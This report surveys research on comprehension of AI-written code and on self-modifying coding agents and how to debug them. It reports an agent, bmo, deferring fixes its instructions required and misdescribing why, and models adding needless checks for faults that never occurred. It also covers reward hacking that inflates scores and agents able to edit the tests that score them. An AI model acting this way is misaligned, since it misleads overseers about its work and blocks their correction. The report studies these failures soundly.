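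A near-tie is odd if one group understood its code much less well. Balepur and colleagues explain it as two effects that cancel out. The agent's users began with more complete games, which helped, but understood them less, which hurt. A simplified statistical model gives the size of each part in percentage points:

17.7 (better starting game) − 20.4 (weaker comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8

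The better starting game helped partly because of the scoring. A game with no logic for placing symbols or for detecting a win automatically failed half of the 12 rules for the extension.

When the researchers compared students whose first games were equally complete, the chatbot's users did better than the agent's. The agent's users therefore owed their small lead to a better start and not to better understanding. But this comparison can't show that using the agent made them worse at extending code. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the outset, but the tool affected how complete the first game was, so students with equally complete games were not necessarily alike.

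Suppose the agent group and the chatbot group each have ten strong students and ten weak ones, and neither tool affects understanding. Strong students who start the extension from a complete game score 80% on it, and weak ones score 40%. In the agent group, all 20 students complete the first game, so they average 60% on the extension. In the chatbot group, only the ten strong students complete it, and they average 80%. Among students with complete games, the chatbot group scores 20 points higher, even though neither tool affected understanding.

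Something like this probably happened, since skill predicted success on the first game among students who used the chatbot but not among those who used the agent. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for skill with a 12-question quiz, which removes some of the problem, but a short quiz can't measure everything that makes someone good at extending code. The split into 17.7 and 20.4 points has the same weakness. A cleaner test would give all students an equally complete game written with their assigned tool.

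### Pasting the task and accepting every edit

Among the agent's users, those who put less effort into prompting and reviewing tended to understand less:

| Habit | Students | Comprehension | Score on earlier skills quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the requirements in as the prompt | 25 | 65% | 67% |
| Described the change in terms of code | 9 | 74% | 68% |
| Sent a new prompt without reviewing, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
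| Accepted the changes file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Nobody assigned these habits, and one student could have several. Students who accepted edits automatically had scored lower on the skills quiz before they started. The pattern remained after adjusting for that score, but understanding may lead to the habits as well as result from them, since a student who already understands the code can more easily describe a change in technical terms. Even the students who reviewed file by file scored below the chatbot group's average.

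One experiment did assign a habit. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, had 78 novices build a course-scheduling app. A third worked without AI, a third used it freely, and a third had to explain each block of AI code before they could add it. A second model judged the explanations and asked guiding questions when they were weak. The researcher then removed everyone's AI, planted a fault in the code that enrolled students in courses, and gave participants 30 minutes to repair it:

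| Group | Repaired the fault | Average time spent building |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69% | 88 minutes |
| AI with required explanations | 62% | 65 minutes |
| AI used freely | 23% | 48 minutes |

This is good evidence that the requirement helped with this repair, though it added about 16 minutes. It is weaker evidence that explaining code helps in general. The novices were prompted to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data behind the page, and the planted fault was an error in those updates, so the explanations may have prepared them for this particular fault. They also received coaching from the second model, which a developer who only resolves to read more carefully would not get.

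### Understanding code and learning a skill

Understanding a particular program is different from knowing how to program, and a developer can have either without the other. An experienced JavaScript programmer, for example, may not recognise a function that an agent wrote an hour ago. Sankaranarayanan's experiment does not separate the two, because the participants were new to both the framework and the code.

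In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used, and randomly gave half of them an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, what pieces of code do and what is wrong with them. The quiz did not ask about the code participants had just produced. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, the average scores were 50% with AI and 67% without. The effect size was 0.74, close to the gap in understanding purpose in the student experiment. The difference was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because developers without AI had encountered more errors and fixed them alone. AI did not make people significantly faster.

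How much people learned again varied with how they used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and the two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

AI can improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised their later scores when they worked without it. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

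*Code with Me or for Me?*, a 2025 Carnegie Mellon study by Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, had twenty regular Copilot users work on similar tasks with Copilot and with the agent OpenHands. The participants were recruited through university mailing lists. The study did not test comprehension or skill, though it is sometimes grouped with these experiments. Participants completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, and correct solutions took half as much of their time with the agent. When asked which tool's output they understood better, 55% chose Copilot, which could be due to chance. All of them were new to agents, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the difference.

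### Professionals, newer models and larger programs

The student experiment lasted an afternoon, and its participants worked for course credit on a game they would not have to maintain. Developers who expect to be called when a program breaks have more reason to read its code. But the game was small enough to learn completely, while developers leave much of a real program unread.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, included professional developers among their 35 participants, though their AI tool was a chat assistant. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone, produced another with the assistant and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted small faults in all three:

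| Code | Faults found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People evidently learned something from prompting and checking, since they did much better on the AI-assisted code than on code they had never seen. The assistant also saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only 30 seconds of searching, although they missed more of the faults. That is worthwhile for a single function. We don't know whether it still is after a hundred functions, because nobody has followed the same developers' understanding of a program as it grows.

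Some studies find no loss of comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program, first without Copilot and then with it. Copilot made them faster but did not significantly change their comprehension scores. The students already knew the program somewhat by the time they used Copilot, which could have hidden a loss.

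GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models could change the result in either direction. They make fewer mistakes, so users have fewer reasons to look inside the code. In Oertel and colleagues' interviews, five participants said their own errors had taught them where to look for faults. Newer models may also write clearer code and better explanations, but these help only users who read them.

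### Does a supervisor need to know every line?

A developer who supervises agents may need to understand a program's design and behaviour without recognising individual lines of its code. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) argues that developers will become less responsible for each detail and more responsible for stating what the software must do and validating the result, though it calls validation the central challenge. Teams already work with partial knowledge. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that no one developer understands all of a large system.

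The monthly report example supports this view. To prevent the regression, the developer needed to know that the yearly report used the same function and that the function left out the end date. They didn't need to know whether it contained a loop or a filter. By this standard, the students' trouble recognising their own snippets is harmless, and the near-tie on predicting changes is what matters. The gap in understanding what each function is for is harder to dismiss, because a function's purpose is part of the design.

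A small study suggests that some developers can learn the design while hardly reading the code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using Copilot's agent on an unfamiliar program of 67,000 lines. Four passed many of the tests and explained their solutions well, averaging 10.8 out of 14 for understanding. They spent only 1.5% of their time viewing code but about a quarter of it watching the agent work, and they checked the running program more than the others did. A fifth developer, who said "I didn't really look at any files," passed more tests than those four did on average but watched the agent less and scored zero for understanding. The sample is too small to show whether watching the agent produced the understanding.

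The harder case is a fault that the agent can't fix or explains wrongly. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) argues that missing understanding becomes harmful when the system fails, because somebody then has to reason about it and nobody can. Neither the students' quiz nor the developers' explanations tested this case.

An experiment could test this by controlling what supervisors learn. Professional developers would maintain a program with agents for several months. One randomly chosen group would read every diff, and another would spend the same hours studying the design and trying out the program. Researchers would then plant faults, including some for which the agent proposes a convincing but wrong fix. They would record how often each group rejected the wrong fixes and how long a correct repair took. If the group that studied the design did as well as the group that read the diffs, supervisors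 could safely leave most lines unread. If it accepted more of the wrong fixes, reading the code would still be worth the time wherever such a mistake does serious harm.

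## How can a coding agent change itself?

A developer's knowledge of an agent is useful only while the agent keeps behaving the same way. Vendors can change that behavior by releasing a new version, and a self-modifying agent can change it too, sometimes in the middle of a task.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) distinguishes changes to the agent from changes to the program it works on. The agent changed the program when it corrected the monthly report, and changed itself when it added "End dates are never included" to the guidance file. That addition made the agent worse, because the rule is wrong for holiday pay. The survey calls an agent "self-evolving" only if its saved changes improve its later work. A successful fix doesn't establish this, because the agent may draw too broad a lesson from it.

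### Four layers, from plain text to model weights

| What changes | Who usually makes the change | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and memory files | The developer or the agent | Usually at the start of the next session | Delete or restore the text |
| Saved skills and tools | The developer or the agent | The next time the agent uses them, which may be during the same task | Restore the old file and repair anything that relied on the new one |
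| Harness code | The vendor's engineers or an automated loop | When the new version starts | Go back to the previous version |
| Model weights | The company that trains the model | When the harness switches to the new model | Go back to the previous model |

**Instruction and memory files** are the easiest to inspect because they are plain text, but a developer has to know they exist. Some of an agent's instructions come with the product and never appear in the user's project. In late October 2026, a user noticed that Claude Code had begun refusing to recreate existing video games. Anthropic had added two sentences to the agent's built-in instructions, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic made this change, not the agent, but a developer who saw only the refusals could not have told whether they came from the vendor, the model or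 a saved memory.

**Skills and tools** are harder to check. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a particular job, such as publishing a new version of a program. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use skills, though this includes skills that people wrote. Some agents write their own tools. Zhou and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which creates small programs while it works on a bug and uses them in the same task. The agent benefits from a new tool immediately, but has little evidence that the tool works when it first uses it. Waiting until the tool has helped on several tasks would give better evidence but delay the benefit.

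**Harness code** runs during every task, so one edit can affect them all. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test on 169 programming tasks in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. Commercial harnesses run to tens of thousands of lines, which makes them hard to inspect. Edits that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, one edit might loosen a test, another might let a tool change files, and a third might remove the approval step for that tool.

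**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training, and no single weight corresponds to a particular lesson. Some research systems use the results of coding tasks to train the model further. If the model picks up a bad habit this way, developers can restore the old weights, but they then lose everything else it learned from the further training. Most self-modifying agents change only their parts outside the model.

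Undoing a change at any layer affects only future work. Deleting the false line about end dates would not fix a holiday pay function that the agent had already written based on it.

### The improvement loop

An agent that saves a note after a task may never find out whether the note helped. Self-improving systems add a test. The loop below is a simplified version of the one that Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, another survey:

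```text
current = the starting agent
repeat:
    records   = run current on the practice tasks
    problem   = find a failure that recurs in the records
    candidate = copy current and edit it to fix the problem
    if candidate solves more practice tasks than current
       and does no worse on a separate set of tasks:
        current = candidate
    otherwise:
        discard candidate
```

Suppose an agent attempts 100 practice tasks and fails 40. The records show that in 15 of the failures the agent declared the work complete without running the tests. The system edits the harness so that the agent can't finish until it has run the tests. The new version solves 68 tasks instead of 60 and does no worse on the separate set, so the loop keeps it and starts again from there.

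Either the agent itself or a separate model may propose the edit. It needs full records of many runs, because a single failure may come from a random slip, such as a mistyped search. In experiments reported by Shah and Kathrotia, an editing model given only scores or short summaries made almost no progress, while one that could search the full records found problems that recurred across dozens of runs.

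The separate tasks guard against edits that help only with the practice tasks. For example, the system might add a hint about one project, which would raise the practice score but not help with any other project.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) showed that an agent could run such a loop on its own source code. An earlier system, ADAS, used one agent to do the tasks and a second, fixed agent to improve the first. Robeyns and colleagues used the same agent for both, hoping that as it got better at coding, it would also get better at editing itself, so that gains would build on one another.

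The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. After each round, the system tested the newest version and stored its code and results in an archive. The best version so far then read the archive, chose an improvement and wrote the next version. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000.

One of the tests was a random set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports whose fixes a program can check. The others covered editing files, finding where a project defines a given name, and solving programming puzzles from a collection called LiveCodeBench. These are the results for six of the 16 versions:

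| Version | SWE-bench Verified | File editing | Finding definitions | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 17% | 82% | 35% | 65% |
| 4 | 38% | 88% | 31% | 54% |
| 9 | 47% | 88% | 40% | 61% |
| 13 | 27% | 86% | 40% | 61% |
| 14 | 53% | 94% | 34% | 67% |
| 15 (last) | 51% | 91% | 40% | 71% |

The rise from 17% to 53% compares the starting version with the highest-scoring one. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the highest of 16 scores is likely to be partly luck. Luck can't explain the whole rise, since versions 9 to 12 all scored between 44% and 47%. But the system also used these 50 tasks to choose which version to build on, so the gain might be smaller on other bug reports.

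The starting agent also had plenty of room to improve. It could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, and the researchers stopped each task after five minutes. The agent soon wrote itself tools that changed only the necessary lines, and later wrote one that used the structure of Python code to find definitions. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing, which would matter less in an ordinary SWE-bench test without such a short time limit.

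The system chose the best version by a combined score for success, cost and time:

score = 0.5 × success + 0.25 × (1 − cost ÷ $10) + 0.25 × (1 − seconds ÷ 300)

The scoring formula halved the result if the agent ran out of time. An agent that solves a task in two minutes for $2 scores 0.85, and one that spends the same time and money but fails scores 0.35. An agent that gives up immediately at no cost scores 0.5, so the formula rewards quitting over trying and failing. The agent did not learn to quit, and its last version still spent nearly two minutes on an average task. But the formula makes the improvement look much smaller than the headline figure. If the four tests count equally and the penalty for running out of time is left out, the combined score rose from about 0.59 to 0.68.

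The same method barely helped in a second experiment on difficult mathematics and science questions. Changing the harness helps most when the harness limits the model's performance. Working alone, o3-mini, a reasoning model inside the agent, already scored 87% and 79% on the two sets of questions, while the whole agent averaged 76%. In many runs, the agent just passed the question to o3-mini. Some of the reasoning aids the agent added to itself may have interrupted a model that reasoned well without them.

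These experiments don't show whether the gains built on one another, as the researchers had hoped. Testing that would require a second run in which the original agent made every edit, to compare how quickly the two improved. The researchers also found it hard to get original ideas from the agent. Its first few ideas influenced the later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as storing copies of open files, often kept producing variations on it.

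### Building on versions that are not the best

The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, addresses this problem by letting the agent return to older versions. Both systems keep an archive, but the Self-Improving Coding Agent always builds on the highest-scoring version. The Darwin Gödel Machine can also build on lower-scoring ones, so its archive grows into a tree with many branches.

Suppose version A solves 40% of the tasks. Version B adds a tool that collects error messages, but solves only 35% because the messages are so long that they crowd out other information. A system that always builds on the best version would return to A and might never try the tool again. The Darwin Gödel Machine might instead edit B to shorten the messages and reach 50%. However, it also spends time and money on many branches that produce no improvement.

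In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can change only part of the process that improves it. It can rewrite its file-editing tools, which it uses both to do tasks and to edit itself, so a better tool helps with both. But it can't change the procedure, written by people, that picks a version of the agent, examines its failures and requests a change. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, combines the part that does the tasks and the part that proposes improvements in a single program, and lets the agent edit both. The agent could, for example, add a record of which earlier edits had helped and consult it before proposing another.

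Shah and Kathrotia conclude that letting a system rewrite its own improvement process can give it better ways to search for edits, but uses more computing power. They cite an experiment in which unrestricted self-editing of this kind produced the highest score on the practice tasks but almost no gain on different ones. The self-editing also more than doubled the text the model processed per task.

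### What later systems do differently

These early results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much. Shah and Kathrotia's survey from November 2026 covers more than a dozen newer systems, many of which restrict what the agent may change at once. In one experiment, an agent that edited every part of its harness together did worse on new tasks than its original version. Edits can conflict, for instance when one shortens the output of commands and removes an error message that another relies on. Newer systems often improve one part at a time, combine the parts and then test the whole. In Shah and Kathrotia's own tests, this approach beat both rewriting the whole harness and changing only the instructions, though they were testing a method they recommend.

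Some newer findings suggest that a better coder isn't necessarily much better at improving itself. In experiments that separated proposing edits from coding with them, medium-sized models proposed edits about as useful as those from the strongest models. Agents of middling strength benefited most from the edits, because very weak models couldn't follow the new instructions and the strongest needed them mainly on long, complex tasks. The results for medium-sized models come from edits to instructions and skills, so they may not hold for complicated changes to harness code.

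Different systems nonetheless keep arriving at similar edits:

- **Checks before finishing.** The harness refuses to let the agent stop until it has run the tests, confirmed that the required files exist or looked through the diff for leftovers. Some versions have a second agent review the change.
- **Loop breakers.** The harness counts repeated failures and, after several, tells the agent to reconsider its approach.
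- **Recovery from empty replies.** A model sometimes uses up its allowance of text on reasoning and never requests an action. The harness summarises the reasoning and asks the model to continue.
- **Memory between commands.** The harness restores settings, such as the current folder, that would otherwise disappear after each command.

Agents that operate programs by clicking on the screen also acquire checks that each click had an effect.

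Checks that run before the agent finishes produce some of the largest gains, because stopping too early is one of the most common ways agents fail. These checks resemble the hooks that some developers already write by hand, and an experienced engineer could probably have thought of everything on the list. An automated loop can still save work by finding which edits a particular model needs. When different models started with the same harness and tasks, one added a loop breaker, another a review of its changes, and a third a way to preserve settings between commands. A harness that suits one model can therefore be wrong for another, so a company that switches models may have to run the loop again.

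Commercial coding agents mostly change the parts of themselves that people can read. Zhou and colleagues found that products favour saved files users can inspect and harnesses users can edit. They also found that most evaluations still measure whether an agent completes individual tasks. To show that a saved change helped, researchers would need to compare the updated agent with a copy frozen before the change, on tasks neither has seen.

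### Agents that write their own source code

A weaker form of self-modification is already routine at AI companies. Developers ask a coding agent to change its own source code, and a person decides whether to merge the result. Merged changes reach users with the next release. In *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, 龙 reports that Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that people building a coding agent would of course use it on itself.

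Here an engineer chooses the problem and decides whether to accept the edit, whereas in the automated loop a program does both by comparing scores. For example, an engineer might ask the agent to shorten its permission prompts. The engineer might then reject the diff because the new wording leaves out the file name, an omission that a benchmark would probably have missed.

Company figures suggest how common the practice is, although they cover all of a company's code and not just the agent's:

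| Company | Share of new code that AI wrote | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Low single digits | Before February 2025 |
| Anthropic | More than 80% | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | More than 90% | September 2026 |
| Google | 50% | Autumn 2025 |
| Google | 75% | April 2026 |

Anthropic's first two figures come from its *When AI builds itself* and the third from its filing for a stock market listing, which Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figures and notes that engineers approve the code. The companies may count differently. Anthropic's filing gives a share of "contributions" without defining the word, and does not disclose how much of the code reaches users without human edits, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic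 en septiembre* (2026) points out. The figures also serve as advertising for the companies' products. Even so, the teams that build coding agents probably don't use them much less than their colleagues do.

Knowing who wrote the code doesn't reliably show who directed the work. Anthropic also rates how far AI has taken over its research and development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of this work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. OpenAI likewise describes people as still central to its research.

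A person's approval matters less if they barely examine the change. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested it on past code and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat website. OpenAI requires an automated security scan of every pull request and blocks those that fail. Sottiaux expects machines to take over checking correctness and security, and wants people to focus on whether a change is worth making. An engineer who agrees to the purpose of a harness change and merges it unread is relying on automated checks to establish that the code is sound, much as the improvement loop does.

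The same arrangement applies to model weights. Claude helps produce training data, run experiments and test new models, so each version contributes to the next. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. According to Infobae, this applies even if such autonomy becomes technically possible.

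## How can people debug an agent that changes itself?

People can debug a self-modifying agent by stopping it from editing itself, restoring the version that failed, and comparing that version with an earlier one on the same tasks. This requires a saved copy of every version and a record of what each one did. The comparison can still mislead because an agent's results vary from run to run, its edits can interfere with one another, and it may have changed the tests that score it.

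### What ordinary debugging assumes

A fix to a self-modifying agent is hard to check because other parts of the agent may change between runs, the fault may not appear every time, and the developer may not know what the right result is. A developer who fixes a wrong total in a monthly report has none of these problems, and can check the fix by running the report before and after the change.

Suppose that in March the agent writes a holiday pay function that leaves out the last day of each holiday, because it follows its own note that end dates are never included. In April a developer notices the error and repeats the request to see how it happened. The agent has since reworded the note, so this time it writes the function correctly. The developer can still repair the faulty function like any other code, but the second run doesn't show why the agent got it wrong. To reproduce the mistake,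 the developer needs the agent's instructions, memory, tools, harness code and model as they were in March.

Restoring all of these may still not bring the failure back, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, measured this variation in 35 releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. They gave every release the same 50 bug reports twice and used the same model throughout. In 12.3% of cases, a release fixed a bug in one run and failed to fix it in the other. About half of these would be a success followed by a failure, which is roughly 6% of all cases. Since the releases fixed only 30.5% of the bugs on average, about one successful fix in five would have failed on a second try with nothing changed:

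6.15 ÷ 30.5 ≈ 20%

One failure after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Repeating the task can give stronger evidence. If a task normally succeeds four times in five, three failures in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The developer also needs a test that the agent can't influence. The monthly report can't alter the test that checks it, but an agent that can edit its own harness may be able to change which tests run, which results the harness saves and how it calculates the score.

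### Edits that help alone and fail together

Suppose an agent edits its harness to try each failing command three times, which helps when a network connection drops. It also adds a loop breaker that steps in after three failed commands. With both edits in place, a single mistyped command counts as three failures, so the agent gives up on a sound approach after one slip. The results on 100 tasks might look like this:

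| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 60 |
| With retries | 64 |
| With the loop breaker | 65 |
| With both | 57 |

A developer who tested each edit separately would accept both. Testing every pair would reveal the conflict, but the number of pairs grows quickly:

pairs among n edits = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten accepted edits make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. Testing every pair on 100 tasks would take 4,500 runs and would still miss conflicts that occur only when three edits are combined.

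An improvement loop that adds one edit at a time avoids most of this work, because it tests each new edit together with those it has already kept. If the retries are edit 3 and the loop breaker is edit 8, the score drops when the loop tries edit 8. But noise can hide the drop, and the developer may notice a problem only after edit 10. The developer can then find edit 8 in about four comparisons by testing a version from the middle of the history, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. The developer can remove edit 8 and lose its benefit, or remove the seven earlier edits one at a time to find which one conflicts with it.

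*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how well separate improvements combine. An agent improved five parts of a harness separately, including the loop, the tools and the check for whether a task is finished. The researchers tested each version of the harness on 89 tasks, three times each. The original harness succeeded in 127 of the 267 attempts, and each improved part alone added 5 to 8 successes. Those gains sum to 31, but the five parts together added only 13, even after an extra round of edits to remove conflicts.

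Some of the shortfall may come from edits that fix the same failure, since the second one then adds nothing. Chance could also explain much of such small differences.

### Changes that nobody on the team made

An agent's behaviour can also change because its provider changed something. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a wave of complaints in early 2026 to three changes of its own:

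| Start | Change | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Claude Code reasoned less by default, to respond faster | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | The harness was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour's break | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April | A built-in instruction limited the length of replies | Together with other prompt changes, it made the code worse | 20 April |

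The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug from its staff. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic later had two of its models review the same code, along with the related code they needed. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

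Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the built-in prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop. The company had tested the instruction for weeks before release without seeing any harm.

None of these three changes affected the model itself, but providers can also introduce faults into the service that runs a model. Willison (2025) relays an earlier notice about a bug that lowered the quality of some responses from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September 2025.

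Many agents also install new harness releases automatically, and users who notice a decline afterwards tend to blame the model. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' test, 35 releases running on the same model fixed between 23% and 39% of the bugs, with no significant improvement over time. Even if the releases had been equally good, variation between runs would have spread their scores over about 10 percentage points. Differences between the releases therefore probably caused only part of the 16-point range.

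A change by the model provider can make a harmless self-edit look harmful or hide the damage from a bad one. To separate the two effects, a developer can keep a copy of the agent from before the edit and run both versions on the same day. Suppose the agent solved 90 of 100 tasks the week before the edit, and the edited version solves 84. If the old copy now solves only 83, the edit probably didn't cause the drop.

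### Two weeks with bmo

One of the fullest accounts of working with a self-modifying agent comes from an employee of ngrok, a networking company. The author built a coding agent called bmo and used it for almost all their coding over two weeks in early 2026. It began with three tools, for running commands, loading skills and reloading its tools after a change. Its harness and instructions set up four loops for improving itself:

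- **Build it now.** When something goes wrong during a task, bmo interrupts the task to build or repair a tool, then uses the tool straight away.
- **Active learning.** During each session, bmo records the user's corrections and preferences.
- **Self-reflection.** At the end of each session, bmo writes down what went well, what was slow and what to do differently.
- **Battery change.** Every ten sessions, bmo analyses its records and builds improvements from a list of postponed ideas.

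Over nearly 100 sessions and eight battery changes, this produced 11 new tools and seven skills. Some clearly helped. In the first week, the author asked bmo to check whether a development server started correctly. The agent started the server but couldn't stop it, so the author had to shut down both by hand without getting an answer. By the second week, bmo had a tool that started the server, tested it and shut it down.

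The loops that depended on bmo noticing something during another task hardly worked. It had a skill for immediately recording the user's corrections and preferences, which listed signs to look for, such as the user saying "no" or repeating an instruction, but it used that skill only twice in more than 60 sessions. The reflection at the end of each session, which had a fixed time and fixed questions, happened every time.

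The agent also put off nearly all its repairs. Its instructions were to build tools as soon as it ran into trouble, but it built or substantially improved only two tools during other work. It saved the remaining ideas in `OPPORTUNITIES.md` for the next battery change.

When the author asked why, bmo replied that the battery change had given it a safe place to put problems. It then wrote itself a skill for immediately fixing anything that would take less than five minutes, and repaired a broken search tool. The author praised it, but in later sessions it went back to postponing fixes.

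bmo's author found that the model was good at analysing past sessions and proposing changes when that was its only task, but did badly when it had to look for improvements while doing something else. These findings don't fully support the author's broader conclusion that a person had to supply the diagnosis: "bmo can't self-diagnose, but it can follow a diagnosis I provide." The author had rejected using a separate agent to analyse sessions as contrary to the idea of bmo, but was exploring one by the end.

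### What bmo wrote and what the records show

According to bmo, it neglected the learning skill because it was good at following set procedures and bad at sustained vigilance. While preparing the post, the author found a more ordinary cause. The author had mistakenly never included an adequate description of the skill in bmo's instructions. The author corrected this but doubted that the correction would be enough, and gave no figures from after the change.

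The author has a different theory about the postponed repairs. Because the model keeps seeing the name `OPPORTUNITIES.md`, adding an idea to that file becomes a likely next step. The theory is plausible, but the author didn't test it. A simple test would be to remove the file from a random half of the sessions and count the repairs in each half.

Some of the figures for bmo's tools are also inconsistent. The post gives the general command tool a success rate of 84%, and bmo wrote that relying on it for familiar jobs reduced reliability. But the log in the same post records 622 successes in 676 calls, or 92%. The command tool looks less reliable than `safe_read`, a specialised file-reading tool with a reported success rate of 87%, if the 84% figure is used, but more reliable if the 92% figure is used. The two figures may come from different dates or different ways of counting, and the tools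 do different jobs, so neither figure shows which tool is better designed.

An agent's account of itself can still suggest where to look. For example, bmo's remark about vigilance could have led the author to check what its instructions said about the skill.

### Is a fall from 96% to 88% real?

The post also reports that the success rate of `safe_read` fell from 96% to 88%. An edit may have damaged the tool, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of calls. With 50 calls before and 50 after, successes would have fallen from 48 to 44. Even if the tool's true success rate had stayed at 92%, a difference of four or more successes in either direction would occur about one time in five.

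A standard formula gives the number of calls needed in each period:

calls = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The 7.84 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real change at 80%. For `safe_read`:

calls = 7.84 × (0.96 × 0.04 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 176

The author would therefore need roughly 180 calls before the change and 180 after it. The formula also assumes the calls are independent, but an agent that is looking in the wrong folder may fail ten times in a row for that one reason, so the number needed is higher.

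An agent like bmo changes too quickly to collect that much evidence. If the log covers all of its nearly 100 sessions, it used the command tool about seven times per session. At that rate, 180 calls take about 26 sessions, and bmo would have gone through at least two more battery changes by then. Checking many tools also produces false alarms. If none of the 11 new tools had changed, and each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 43%:

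1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 43%

A real fall may still not be the tool's fault, because the mix of tasks may have changed. Suppose `safe_read` succeeds 98% of the time when the user gives the file's location, and 58% of the time when the model guesses it. If guesses rise from 5% of calls to 25%, the overall rate falls from 96% to 88% without any change to the tool:

before: 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 58% = 96%

after: 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 58% = 88%

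The developer can rule this out by giving the old and new versions the same set of files to read. The test also takes minutes instead of weeks.

### Repairs for faults that never happened

An agent that looks for faults in its own records may find some that aren't there. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records of a simple board game. In 12 runs per condition, each of five models decided which protective checks to add to a harness. One available check would block a "special-rule violation".

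The models added the check in all 60 runs when the records contained an illegal move of that kind, and in none when every move was legal and the records showed no pattern. When every move was legal but the same square happened to come up repeatedly, they added it in 15 of 60 runs and described a violation that had not occurred. One model accounted for 11 of those 15 runs.

The models stopped making false diagnoses when the researchers told them that the list of rules was complete, or when the instructions no longer implied that something had gone wrong. But in an improvement loop that could only add checks, false diagnoses returned even when the instructions didn't imply a failure. The needless check that resulted stayed in place because it blocked nothing and did not affect the score. These results suggest asking an agent "Does anything need fixing?" instead of "What went wrong?", and confirming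 that the failure it describes appears in the records.

### Higher scores without a better agent

An improvement loop can also go wrong through reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between score and real improvement on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. Their agents worked towards a score too, although they were improving programs rather than themselves. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined the same features. A program that met the requirements should have passed both sets.

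The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew with the size of the program. For the worst tenth of runs, it was at least about 27 percentage points larger for each tenfold increase in code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap includes ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate exploits, which were rare. In most cases, the agents had built features that worked separately but not together.

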